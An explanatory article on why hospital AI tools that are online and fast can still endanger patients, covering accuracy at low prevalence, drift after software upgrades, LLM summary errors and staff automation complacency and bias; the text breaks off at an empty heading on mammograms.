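# When hospital AI is running but not safe: detecting unintended reliance by staff

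## What it means for a hospital AI tool to be available, and to be safe

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to sort scans by urgency, mark suspected disease on images, estimate which patients are getting worse, and write or search medical notes. IT departments monitor these tools much as they do other software, checking that they are online, respond quickly and run without software errors. Patient safety also depends on which cases reach the tool, how accurate it is on them, and what staff do when it produces an output or fails to produce one.

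An illustration, adapted from a hypothetical case in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists: an emergency department has an AI tool that moves abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. On a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan. The tool is online, results are coming back in seconds, and every light on the IT dashboard is green. The radiographer taking the scan notices the abnormality but does not alert anyone, assuming that the tool will push the case up the list. The tool was never meant for children. The scan sits in the same queue as the adult cases for several hours before the radiologist opens it. (The dashboard is an addition; the rest follows the College's account.)

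### What an uptime figure covers

Technical availability means that a tool is online, receives its data and returns outputs within its specified time. Suppliers usually express it as a percentage of the year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a promise of 99.9% uptime allows 0.001 × 8,760, or about 8.8 hours of outage, which could fall in one night or be spread out as 86 seconds every day. For the other 8,751 hours, the figure indicates only that the tool was running. Paying for 99.99% uptime would add just under eight hours of running time a year.

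Wrong results can affect far more scans than outages do, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a department sends the tool ten scans an hour, day and night. About 88 scans a year fall within the permitted outage, and the tool processes the other 87,500 or so. If it is wrong on 1% of those, it returns about 875 wrong results, all on time and all counted towards uptime. Staff can notice an outage and work without the tool, but a wrong result appears in the same format and place as a right one.

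An uptime figure can also cover less than the definition above, since a server may answer every test request while scans fail to reach it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when the operational data that a system produces as a by-product can support claims about how well it works. Uptime figures support claims only about uptime, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, wants monitoring to cover clinical relevance, performance drift and unintended consequences as well.

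### What safety adds

Operational safety means that the tool, its users and the surrounding workflow together keep the risk to patients acceptably low in daily use. Someone in the hospital has to judge what level of risk is acceptable, and that judgement can't be read from server logs. Even a very accurate tool can be part of an unsafe workflow, and an outage can be safe if staff notice it and can do the work themselves.

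Safety failures include more than injuries. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) gives the common definition of a patient safety event, which is any process, action or omission that causes or could cause patient harm. The child's delayed scan qualifies even if the child recovers fully. The white paper, from Duke University's health policy institute, also finds no widely adopted organisational practices for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI tools.

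A hospital also cannot be reassured by a lack of complaints. Patients and families are often the first to detect harm in ordinary care, but as Joyce and colleagues point out, they mostly cannot see the AI tools, so a report of a late diagnosis may never mention one. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) also says that user complaints and sentinel events (serious incidents that trigger an investigation) are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

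### The kinds of tool

Five kinds of tool recur in the evidence. Image triage tools, like the one in the illustration, reorder a radiologist's worklist so that suspected emergencies come first. They change when a doctor looks at a scan, but the doctor still has to interpret it. Image detection tools mark or report a suspected finding, such as a lung cancer on a chest X-ray. Much of the evidence comes from imaging because most of the products do. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration as of December 2025, and that many of these systems run with limited means of monitoring their performance.

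Risk scores turn data from a patient's record into a number or an alert about a risk such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, draft messages and notes that a clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign.

Chatbots answer clinical questions, often about one patient's electronic record. Stanford Health Care built one called ChatEHR, and more than 4,000 of its clinicians had started using it by the time of Keyes's talk *Trust but verify* (2025). Duke's chatbot, Scout, cites the source in the record for each claim in an answer, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). These citations make answers quicker to check, but clinicians may not open them.

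An issue brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician who receives a cancer flag, a sepsis warning or a drafted message as "the final filter". It also casts doubt on the assumption behind this arrangement, that people review AI output effectively and consistently.

### Intended use and reliance

A tool's intended use is the task, patients, users and setting for which the maker designed and tested it. This can be hard to find out. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that regulators do not routinely publish a tool's intended use and target population, and cites a 2025 study in which suitability for children remained unclear for 41% of devices.

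Reliance means letting the tool's output, or lack of output, affect what one does. It is a behaviour, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A radiologist who thinks poorly of a triage tool still relies on it if she works through the list in the order the tool sets.

Hospitals have AI tools so that staff can rely on them when they are right. Over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that staff accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose a tool gives 200 outputs, 180 right and 20 wrong, and staff accept 171 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The under-reliance rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%, and the over-reliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A more accurate tool produces fewer wrong outputs, which leaves fewer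 cases from which to estimate the over-reliance rate. Over-reliance may come from automation complacency (checking less because the tool has usually worked) or automation bias (giving its output more weight than the other evidence warrants), but the rate does not distinguish between them.

Unintended reliance means depending on the tool for a task, patient group or safety check that its designers did not mean it to cover. The radiographer in the illustration relied on the tool for a child and let it replace her own call to the radiologist, neither of which its designers intended. The tool did not have to produce a wrong output for this to happen, because she acted on what she expected it to do.

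### Measuring a tool against the truth

Judging an output wrong requires a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the truth. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging when those are unavailable. A report is a weak reference if the radiologist had already seen the tool's output, because an error that appears in both the output and the report is then counted as correct.

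A hospital that has a reference standard can sort every case into one of four cells. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) provides a small real example. In September 2021, one hospital's emergency department ran a tool for detecting large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major artery in the brain that causes severe strokes. Over 27 days, 48 patients had the relevant scan, and two of them had a blockage. The counts below follow from the totals and positive predictive value in the paper.

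| | Blockage | No blockage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raised an alarm | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tool raised no alarm | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 2 | 46 | 48 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 2 out of 2 (100%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 42 out of 46 (91%, though the paper gives 92%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 2 out of 6 (33%).

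The maker had reported a positive predictive value of 95–98%. The value in this emergency department was lower mainly because the condition was rarer there: about 4% of patients had a blockage, compared with between 45% and 62% in the maker's data. If the department had tested 46 patients with a blockage and 46 without, the tool would have raised 46 true alarms and 4 false ones at the same sensitivity and specificity, a positive predictive value of 92%. Radiologists using the same tool would then have found that most of its alarms were correct.

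The hospital stopped using the tool. Scaringi and colleagues attribute this to a misperception, since the algorithm was as accurate as advertised. That seems a little unfair to the radiologists, because someone who has to respond to alarms cares how often they are right, and four of these six were wrong. The evidence for the tool's sensitivity is also very weak, because two detections out of two are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 16%. The table also doesn't show whether staff acted on the false alarms or would have caught a missed blockage.

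Before a tool influences care, hospitals can collect such counts by running it in shadow mode, on real cases with its outputs hidden from clinicians. The radiologists' reports then stay independent of the tool. For a tool that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung, which can collapse it), the Royal College of Radiologists proposes calculating an "enhanced detection rate" in this phase, which is the share of confirmed cases that the original report missed and the tool flagged. If radiologists missed 5 of 50 confirmed cases and the tool flagged 3 of those 5, the rate would be 3 out of 50, or 6%.

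That figure is an upper limit on what the tool could add. It assumes that radiologists would accept all three correct flags and still find the other cases as they did before. Shadow mode cannot test either assumption because radiologists do not see the tool's output, so over-reliance can only appear after the tool goes live.

### People, process and product

The Royal College of Radiologists divides monitoring into people, process and product, following a 2025 paper by Dean and colleagues. The people area covers whether all users use the AI as clinically intended. The process area covers whether the tool handles all the relevant imaging and delivers results promptly. The product area covers whether it detects findings accurately.

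An uptime dashboard covers part of process and neither of the other two. It can show that results come back promptly, but not that the tool received all the relevant imaging, because a scan that never reaches the tool generates no error. To detect missing scans, somebody has to compare the number the tool received with the number the scanners produced. Some suppliers also report how often the tool flags an abnormality. A sudden change in that rate can suggest a problem with the product, but it doesn't show which flags are wrong.

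The radiographer's silence relates to the people question, on which the guidance is less detailed than on product. The guidance gives formulas and a worked audit protocol for accuracy. For human behaviour, it suggests tracking how often staff and AI disagree, gathering user feedback, and training staff to override wrong outputs, but it gives no formula for over-reliance. It also covers only imaging tools that bear on clinical decisions, so it leaves out record chatbots and tools that draft messages.

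*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring scheme, which covers generative AI and is organised around system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means keeping the system running, detecting runtime errors and noticing when changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have unintended effects. Performance means keeping the system accurate as changes in medical practice alter the input data. Impact means that the system continues to benefit clinicians and patients. Each tool has a monitoring plan that sets out which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change and what that person should do.

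System integrity corresponds roughly to what the College calls process, and performance to what it calls product. An uptime dashboard therefore covers only part of system integrity. Impact has no exact match among the College's three areas, although the guidance asks departments to follow the effects on care. The PROTEUS trial, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, is a good reason to measure impact separately from accuracy, because the tool's strong results on past data did not translate into better outcomes along the care pathway.

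The schemes differ most in how they treat staff. The College treats staff behaviour as something to monitor, while Stanford, as Keyes explains it, uses clinicians' judgements to evaluate the model. In his example, an LLM checks a patient's notes against the criteria for a specialist appointment and recommends for or against a referral, citing evidence from the chart. A clinician agrees or disagrees, and the record system stores the decision. If disagreement rises, data scientists investigate, because documentation habits may have changed or the prompt may need work.

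This works as long as the clinicians are checking. Keyes believes they are. In his account, they read the model's justification eagerly and test it against their own clinical reasoning. He does not measure how often they do so, and if they did it less, disagreement could fall without any change in the model. A hospital using this scheme needs a separate measure of checking to detect unintended reliance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* divides monitoring into technical, clinical and organisational categories, which leave room for such a measure. It places response time under technical, doctors' overrides of the algorithm under clinical, and use outside the tool's instructions under organisational, where the radiographer's assumption about the child's scan would belong.

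## How a tool that runs correctly can still put patients at risk

A scan passes through several computer systems and several people before it changes a patient's treatment. Suppose a 78-year-old man who takes a blood thinner falls at home and arrives at the emergency department confused. He has a small bleed inside his skull. When everything works, the scanner sends his CT images to an AI triage tool, the tool scores them above its alarm threshold, and the scan moves to the top of the worklist. A radiologist confirms the bleed and phones the emergency doctor, who gives a drug to reverse the blood thinner. The next morning an LLM summarises the man's record for the ward team, who need to know that he must not restart the blood thinner yet.

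Each of these steps can fail while the tool stays online and returns its results on time.

### Changed inputs

Developers train an imaging tool on images from particular scanners and image-processing software. If a hospital later updates either, the tool's scores can shift even though the tool itself has not changed.

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where an AI tool's recall rate (the share of studies it flags for further tests) rose from roughly 17% to nearly 50% after a routine upgrade to the mammography software. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and the tool was highly sensitive to both.

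The remedy was a new cut-off for the new software. The tool gives each study a score and flags those above the cut-off. Suppose that 17% of studies used to score above 40, and that after an upgrade 50% do. Raising the cut-off to the score that only 17% now exceed restores the old workload. But the upgrade may have changed the order of the scores as well as their level, so someone also has to check the new cut-off against known cancers to see whether the tool flags the right women. At this site, recalibration brought the recall rate back to what clinicians expected. Sensitivity stayed high both for cancers found at screening and for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

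A dashboard of uptime and processing speed would have looked normal throughout. A chart of the tool's flag rate would have shown the problem, but the clinicians noticed it anyway because the extra recalls threatened to overwhelm them. They might not have noticed if the recall rate had instead fallen to a third of its old level, because the first effect would have been less work. Some of the missed cancers might not have been found until the next screening round.

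The College's other case is less conspicuous. A hospital installed a new version of a tool that counts and measures nodules (small spots that can be early cancers) on chest CT. Staff noticed discrepancies and compared the two versions' results on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up plan, such as how soon the patient should have another scan.

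The audit compared the two versions only with each other, so it did not establish which was right. It was still useful because it required no reference standard, only a set of old scans and access to both versions. The version number on an IT dashboard would have shown only that the update had succeeded.

### Different patients

A tool can handle some kinds of patient badly even when the images are technically perfect. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) reviews published failures and cites research in which the performance of radiology tools fell by up to 24% on data from outside the developers' collections. For head CT, it reports that accuracy varied with the type and number of bleeds and with previous brain surgery. Motion during the scan can also cause errors. The man in the example is confused and may not lie still, and he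 may have had brain surgery years ago that nobody in the emergency department knows about.

The review is based on a hand search of the literature and includes a warning that researchers seldom publish negative results, so its list probably leaves out many failures. The list also cannot show how common any of the failures is.

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance in a small group of patients. Suppose a hospital checks the tool on 1,000 confirmed bleeds, 100 of them in patients with earlier brain surgery. If the tool detects 95% of the other 900 bleeds and 60% of these 100, its overall sensitivity is 91.5%, which sounds acceptable, but it has missed 40 of the 100 bleeds in the surgery group. The technical log shows nothing unusual about those 40 scans because each arrived in the right format and received a score.

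A hospital's patients also change over time, for example because of a new referral pathway or an ageing population. The College asks departments to watch for these changes because they can affect a tool's performance even when the tool stays the same. Using a tool on patients outside its intended group, such as children, is an extreme version of the same problem.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

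An alarm is less likely to be right when prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) is low, as happened with the stroke tool in Scaringi and colleagues' study. For example, suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 1,000 patients in each of three settings.

| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
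| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

At 10% prevalence, the tool flags 90 of the 100 patients with the condition and 10% of the 900 without it, which is another 90, so half of its alarms are right. At 1%, it flags 9 of 10 patients with the condition and 99 of the 990 without it. Only 9 alarms in 108 are then right. In general, if p is the prevalence,

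positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Results from real tools closely match this arithmetic. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* covers 432 head scans from a trauma emergency department, 52 of which showed a bleed. The tool missed one bleed, measuring 4 by 2 millimetres, but raised 39 false alarms, so its positive predictive value was 57%. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* evaluates a stroke tool in two groups of patients. In the first, about two-thirds had a blocked artery and 92% of alarms were correct. In the second, which included every patient in turn and had fewer blockages, the predictive value fell although sensitivity and specificity held up. At the 4% prevalence that Scaringi and colleagues found in their emergency department,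 the first group's sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of about 20%.

Scaringi and colleagues describe their own stroke tool as an example of the "accuracy paradox". It was right for 92% of patients, even though most of its alarms were false. Accuracy counts every correct result equally, and when a condition is rare, nearly all the correct results are patients who don't have it and whom the tool did not flag. If 1% of patients had the condition, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but would miss every case. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a dashboard that tracks a rare emergency, even when measured properly.

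How much false alarms matter depends on what staff do in response. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that around 40–50% of alarms are false among unselected emergency patients. It describes this as manageable because an alarm only leads a radiologist to read the scan sooner. That is reasonable for a tool that reorders a reading list, but less reasonable for one that phones a stroke team at night.

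### An unsuitable threshold

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the tool then misses more patients. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, the tool in the table would need a specificity of about 99% for half its alarms to be right. A threshold strict enough to achieve this would normally reduce sensitivity.

*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* applied a rule to a tool that detects bleeds on head CT. Any result with a confidence score below 60% counted as suspicious and went to a radiologist. The rule reduced missed bleeds from 19 to 16 but added 73 scans to the radiologists' review load, or about 24 extra reviews for each additional bleed caught. Many departments would accept that trade-off, but one with a single radiologist covering several hospitals overnight might hesitate, and its decision would depend on staffing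 as much as on the algorithm.

A default threshold is somebody else's answer to this question, usually based on different patients. If the man's scan scores 0.48 and the alarm threshold is 0.50, the system logs a completed analysis with a negative result. Unless the hospital also stores the score, the log entry is the same as one for a patient with a healthy brain.

### Late and misrouted results

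Even if the tool detects the bleed, the result still has to reach someone in time. Processing time, one of the operational figures that the College wants suppliers to report, may cover only the period between the tool receiving a scan and sending back a result. If the images wait 90 minutes in a queue on the scanner and the tool then takes two minutes, the processing time measured this way is two minutes.

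Averages can hide long delays as well. If 199 scans take two minutes each and one takes three hours, the mean is still under three minutes. To find the late scan, a hospital needs the longest times as well as the average, measured from the end of the scan to when a clinician opens the result.

A result can also go to the wrong place. The alarm might appear on a worklist that nobody opens overnight, or on the phone of a doctor whose shift has ended. In both cases the software has delivered the message to the address in its settings, so the technical record shows a success.

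Triage also delays the patients it does not flag, because moving one scan up the list moves others down. A patient whose bleed the tool misses may therefore wait longer than they would have without the tool. In the meta-analysis on bleeding, the estimate for a typical emergency department is that fewer than 2% of scans without an alarm (fewer than 20 in every 1,000) contain a bleed, and this is used to support "confident deprioritization". The meta-analysis also gives a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition) of 96.8% from hospitals already using such tools, which would mean 32 bleeds per 1,000. Whether it is safe to put these patients at the bottom of the list depends on how long they would wait there, which a predictive value does not measure.

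### Alerts that nobody acts on

An alert that reaches the right screen on time helps the patient only if somebody responds. If a tool detects 90% of cases and staff act on 60% of its correct alerts, they act on only 54% of all cases. The supplier can still truthfully report a 90% detection rate, and the alert log will show that every alert was sent.

The best-known warning about alert burden concerns a sepsis model from Epic, a large US maker of electronic record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and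 staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

The study also compared the alerts with what doctors had already done. Only 183 of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics. For the other 660, an alert would mostly have told clinicians about a danger they were already treating. This could affect whether people keep reading alerts, because a correct alert that tells them nothing new takes as much attention as a false one. The study measured the model's output, not how staff responded, so it cannot show how many alerts people would have ignored.

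Wong and colleagues found that the model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

These results come from an earlier version of the software. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Local training addresses the problem of patients unlike those the model was trained on, but it also means that one hospital's version may behave differently from another's. Both good results from other hospitals and the bad result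 from 2021 are therefore weaker evidence about the local version.

### Plausible text that is wrong

By the next morning the man is on a ward, and the doctor taking over his care reads an AI summary of his record. A summary has no score or threshold to check. It can be fluent and well organised and still leave out the bleed, or list a medication he has never taken.

Some errors come from the source material. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies* reports a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, added a single fake recommendation to real discharge summaries and gave them to LLMs. They analysed more than a million prompts to nine models across this and two other kinds of test material, and several models treated falsehoods as real medical guidance. If someone has typed the wrong drug into the man's notes, a summariser may repeat it. Mount Sinai's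 *Can Medical AI Lie?* suggests that hospitals use the researchers' dataset to measure how often a model passes on false claims before they depend on that model.

Other errors occur because the summariser doesn't read the whole chart. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes Epic's chart summarisation tool as limited to 24,000 characters or 30 notes. Either the system or the clinician selects the notes, and the system takes recent ones by default. A patient with a long illness can easily have 500 notes, and 30 would be only 6% of them. If the selection leaves out the note explaining why the doctors stopped the blood thinner, the summary can accurately reflect everything the tool read and still omit this crucial fact.

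An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, also from Mount Sinai, evaluates an Epic summariser across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and found that the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so Yesil Science may overstate the loss when it describes this as ignoring more than 94% of the record. However, a reader of the summary cannot tell whether the unused notes were repetitions.

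To count errors, the researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single statements and checked them. They developed it on 30 summaries and then tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary, as hallucinations, meaning claims without support in the record.

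The 12% hallucination rate in the headline comes from detection software, and physicians checked only a small sample of its classifications. They disagreed with the software on about nine statements in that sample. If all such disagreements ran in one direction, the true rate could be about three percentage points higher or lower, and a sample of five summaries is too small to rule out a larger error. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the false statements could hurt anyone.

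The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors looking at the same patient could therefore read different accounts, and a doctor who went back to check a claim might not find it in the new version.

Other studies report much lower rates. Stanford (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on a 24-bed unit where 11 physicians received AI-written discharge summaries by email each morning and could ignore them. A review of 100 summaries found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, and judged 88% to have no potential for harm, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes.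 The study found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%, and considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management.

The tools can't fairly be ranked by these numbers. Stanford's figure is a share of whole summaries, Asgari's a share of sentences, and Mount Sinai's a share of single statements as judged by software. One group may also count as an inaccuracy what another counts as a hallucination. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, did not try to combine published results into a single rate because the definitions and methods differed so much. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations in both studies that counted them separately. Omissions are also harder for a reader to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

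A technical dashboard for a summariser shows response times, failed requests and how often people use it. Epic now counts more than 16 million uses a month of its Insights summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. That figure shows that clinicians open the summaries or that the software produces them, but it doesn't measure whether the summaries are accurate.

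Counting how much clinicians edit the drafts can mislead too, although it seems a better measure. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports on a pilot in 100 hospital admissions, in which trainee doctors edited summaries of each patient's stay. They changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of physicians' drafts, so the AI drafts would have looked better on a dashboard that tracked only edits. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts.

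## Why staff stop checking a tool that is usually right

The trainee doctors in the NYU Langone pilot may have left inaccuracies in the AI drafts because earlier drafts had been fine, so they only skimmed the new ones. This would be automation complacency. Or they may have read every line and believed the draft over the patient's chart, which would be automation bias.

The pilot's results fit both explanations. A hospital would want to know which is right, because a doctor who skims would probably catch the error if she slowed down, but one who read the sentence and believed it might reread it and still sign the note.

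### Complacency, bias and the errors they cause

Research on complacency began with aviation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system checked the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers were supposed to notice any faults the system missed. Those whose system's reliability stayed constant noticed far fewer of these than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Volunteers noticed missed faults much more often when watching the gauges was their only job.

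People seem to have checked less when the system was predictable and something else needed their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same pattern for clinical decision tools. Users are least likely to catch errors when the tool has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A radiologist covering three hospitals at the end of a night shift, with a triage tool that has worked all month, meets all three conditions.

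The usual definition of automation bias comes from Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. They described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a shortcut that saves them from looking for evidence and thinking it through. Their definition covers commission errors (acting on a wrong output) and omission errors (failing to act because the tool gave no prompt).

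Either kind of error could hurt the 78-year-old man with the bleed inside his skull. The ward doctor makes a commission error if she prescribes his blood thinner because the AI summary wrongly lists it as a current medicine. The radiologist makes an omission error if he leaves the scan until morning because the triage tool scored it just below the alarm threshold and didn't flag it. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, defines commission errors more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. By that definition, the ward doctor's mistake counts only if she had such information available, for instance because the emergency notes were open on her screen.

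Omission errors may be harder to avoid. A false alarm directs the radiologist to a spot on the image, where he can see that there is no bleed. Without an alarm, he has to search the whole scan as if the tool didn't exist. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Researchers distinguish complacency from bias in different ways. Someone who misses a fault because the automation did not report it is complacent in the flight simulation but biased under Mosier's definition. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained both as problems of attention. A complacent user attends to other tasks instead of the automated one, while a biased user may look at contrary evidence but give it too little thought. They found both problems in experts as well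 as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent bias.

### When a check is worth the time

Checking takes time that a doctor could spend on other patients. A check pays when

(chance the output is wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) × (harm avoided) > cost of checking.

Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check a drafted message against the chart, and the check finds 80% of errors. The errors are minor, and each one that gets through takes someone an average of 60 minutes to fix. If 10% of drafts are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, more than the two it takes. If the maker then improves the tool so that only 2% of drafts are wrong, the average saving falls to just under a minute, which is less than the check takes. Checking saves time overall only when the error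 rate is above 2 / (0.80 × 60), or about 4.2%.

A missed bleed does far more harm than an hour's lost work. If it were 100 times as bad and the check took just as long, the break-even error rate would be 0.042%, or one output in 2,400. Few tools are that accurate, so this check would nearly always be worth doing.

If staff check a tool less as it improves, some of the improvement disappears. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, staff check 90% of its outputs, and every check catches any error. The errors in the unchecked 10% get through, which is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.0% of all outputs. If a better tool is wrong only 2% of the time but staff check only 20% of its outputs, the errors that get through make up 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6% of all outputs. Staff would have to check half of the better tool's outputs to bring this back down to 1.0%.

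These checking rates are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on the assumption that every check succeeds. The table shows how many errors get through per 1,000 outputs when checks are less effective.

| | Checks find every error | Checks find 80% | Checks find a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong 10% of the time, 90% checked | 10 | 28 | 70 |
| Tool wrong 2% of the time, 20% checked | 16 | 17 | 19 |

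At these checking rates, the better tool lets through more errors only if staff catch more than about 93% of the errors in the output they check. Clinicians in the experiments described below caught far fewer, so a hospital shouldn't choose a less accurate tool just to keep its staff alert. But it should expect a smaller reduction in errors from an upgrade than the accuracy figures suggest. In the middle column, the better tool makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that get through falls only from 28 to 17.

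### Can it be right not to check?

If a check isn't worth the time it takes, skipping it is the right decision, and it seems unfair to call this complacency. Nobody expects a doctor to repeat every blood test by hand. Checking a reliable tool only occasionally is reasonable when an error would do little harm or a colleague would catch it later. The doctor also needs to know roughly how often the tool is wrong for similar patients, and to have a better use for the time.

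Staff often don't know a tool's error rate, partly because they don't see the errors they miss. Someone who checks 20% of the outputs of a tool that is wrong 2% of the time will find about 4 of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. If she judges the tool by the errors she has found, she will think its error rate is 0.4% instead of 2%, and may check even less. Luck can also mislead a doctor who checks everything, because there is a 36% chance that 50 outputs in a row from this tool are all correct.

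The average error rate can also be the wrong one to use when deciding which scans to check. The example tool in the previous section missed 40% of bleeds in patients who had had brain surgery and 5% in everyone else. If bleeds are equally common in both groups, checking an unflagged scan is eight times as valuable for a surgery patient. Checking 20% of scans may be sensible if they include the surgery patients' scans, but a radiologist who checks whenever he has time will miss most of the benefit.

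A doctor saves two minutes by skipping the check, but the patient suffers most of any resulting harm. At the end of a long shift, two minutes may feel like a lot to the doctor, although the patient's risk is the same as it was in the morning.

Properly checking drafted text can take longer than writing it without the tool. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies that drew on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers report that doctors may spend longer editing the AI's replies than they would writing their own. In that case a doctor should write the reply herself, but the draft is already on her screen, and sending it unedited is quicker than correcting it or writing a new one.

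### Heavy workloads and difficult checks

In the flight simulation, people overlooked failures when they had other work to do. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, when the automated output was hard to verify. Their systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, covered 40 studies, six of them from healthcare. It challenged the conclusion of many researchers that automation bias, like the missed failures in the simulation, occurs only when people are multitasking.

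*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns prescribers about errors. Participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no warning, and they acted on warnings that were wrong. The researchers had expected interruptions and more complex tasks to increase these mistakes, but neither had any effect. Correct warnings still greatly reduced prescribing errors.

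These findings are compatible with the flight simulation if people make errors on the two kinds of task for different reasons. A volunteer who glances at an engine gauge can see at once that something is wrong, so she misses a failure mainly because she isn't looking. A radiologist can study a faint shadow on a mammogram for a minute, remain unsure, and may then accept the tool's answer. In the formula, a heavy workload increases the effort of checking, while a difficult case lowers the chance that a check finds the error. A quieter shift would therefore help the volunteer more than the radiologist. The evidence is patchy, though, as Lyell and Coiera found that studies reported the bias in very different ways and few tested it statistically against a control condition.

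Text from an LLM can be especially laborious to check. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a scan by looking at it, but a doctor who wants to know whether a summary has left something out has to read the chart, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) suggests that this difference may explain why AI has improved detection in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but has not clearly improved open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because no trial in the review tested it.

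### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

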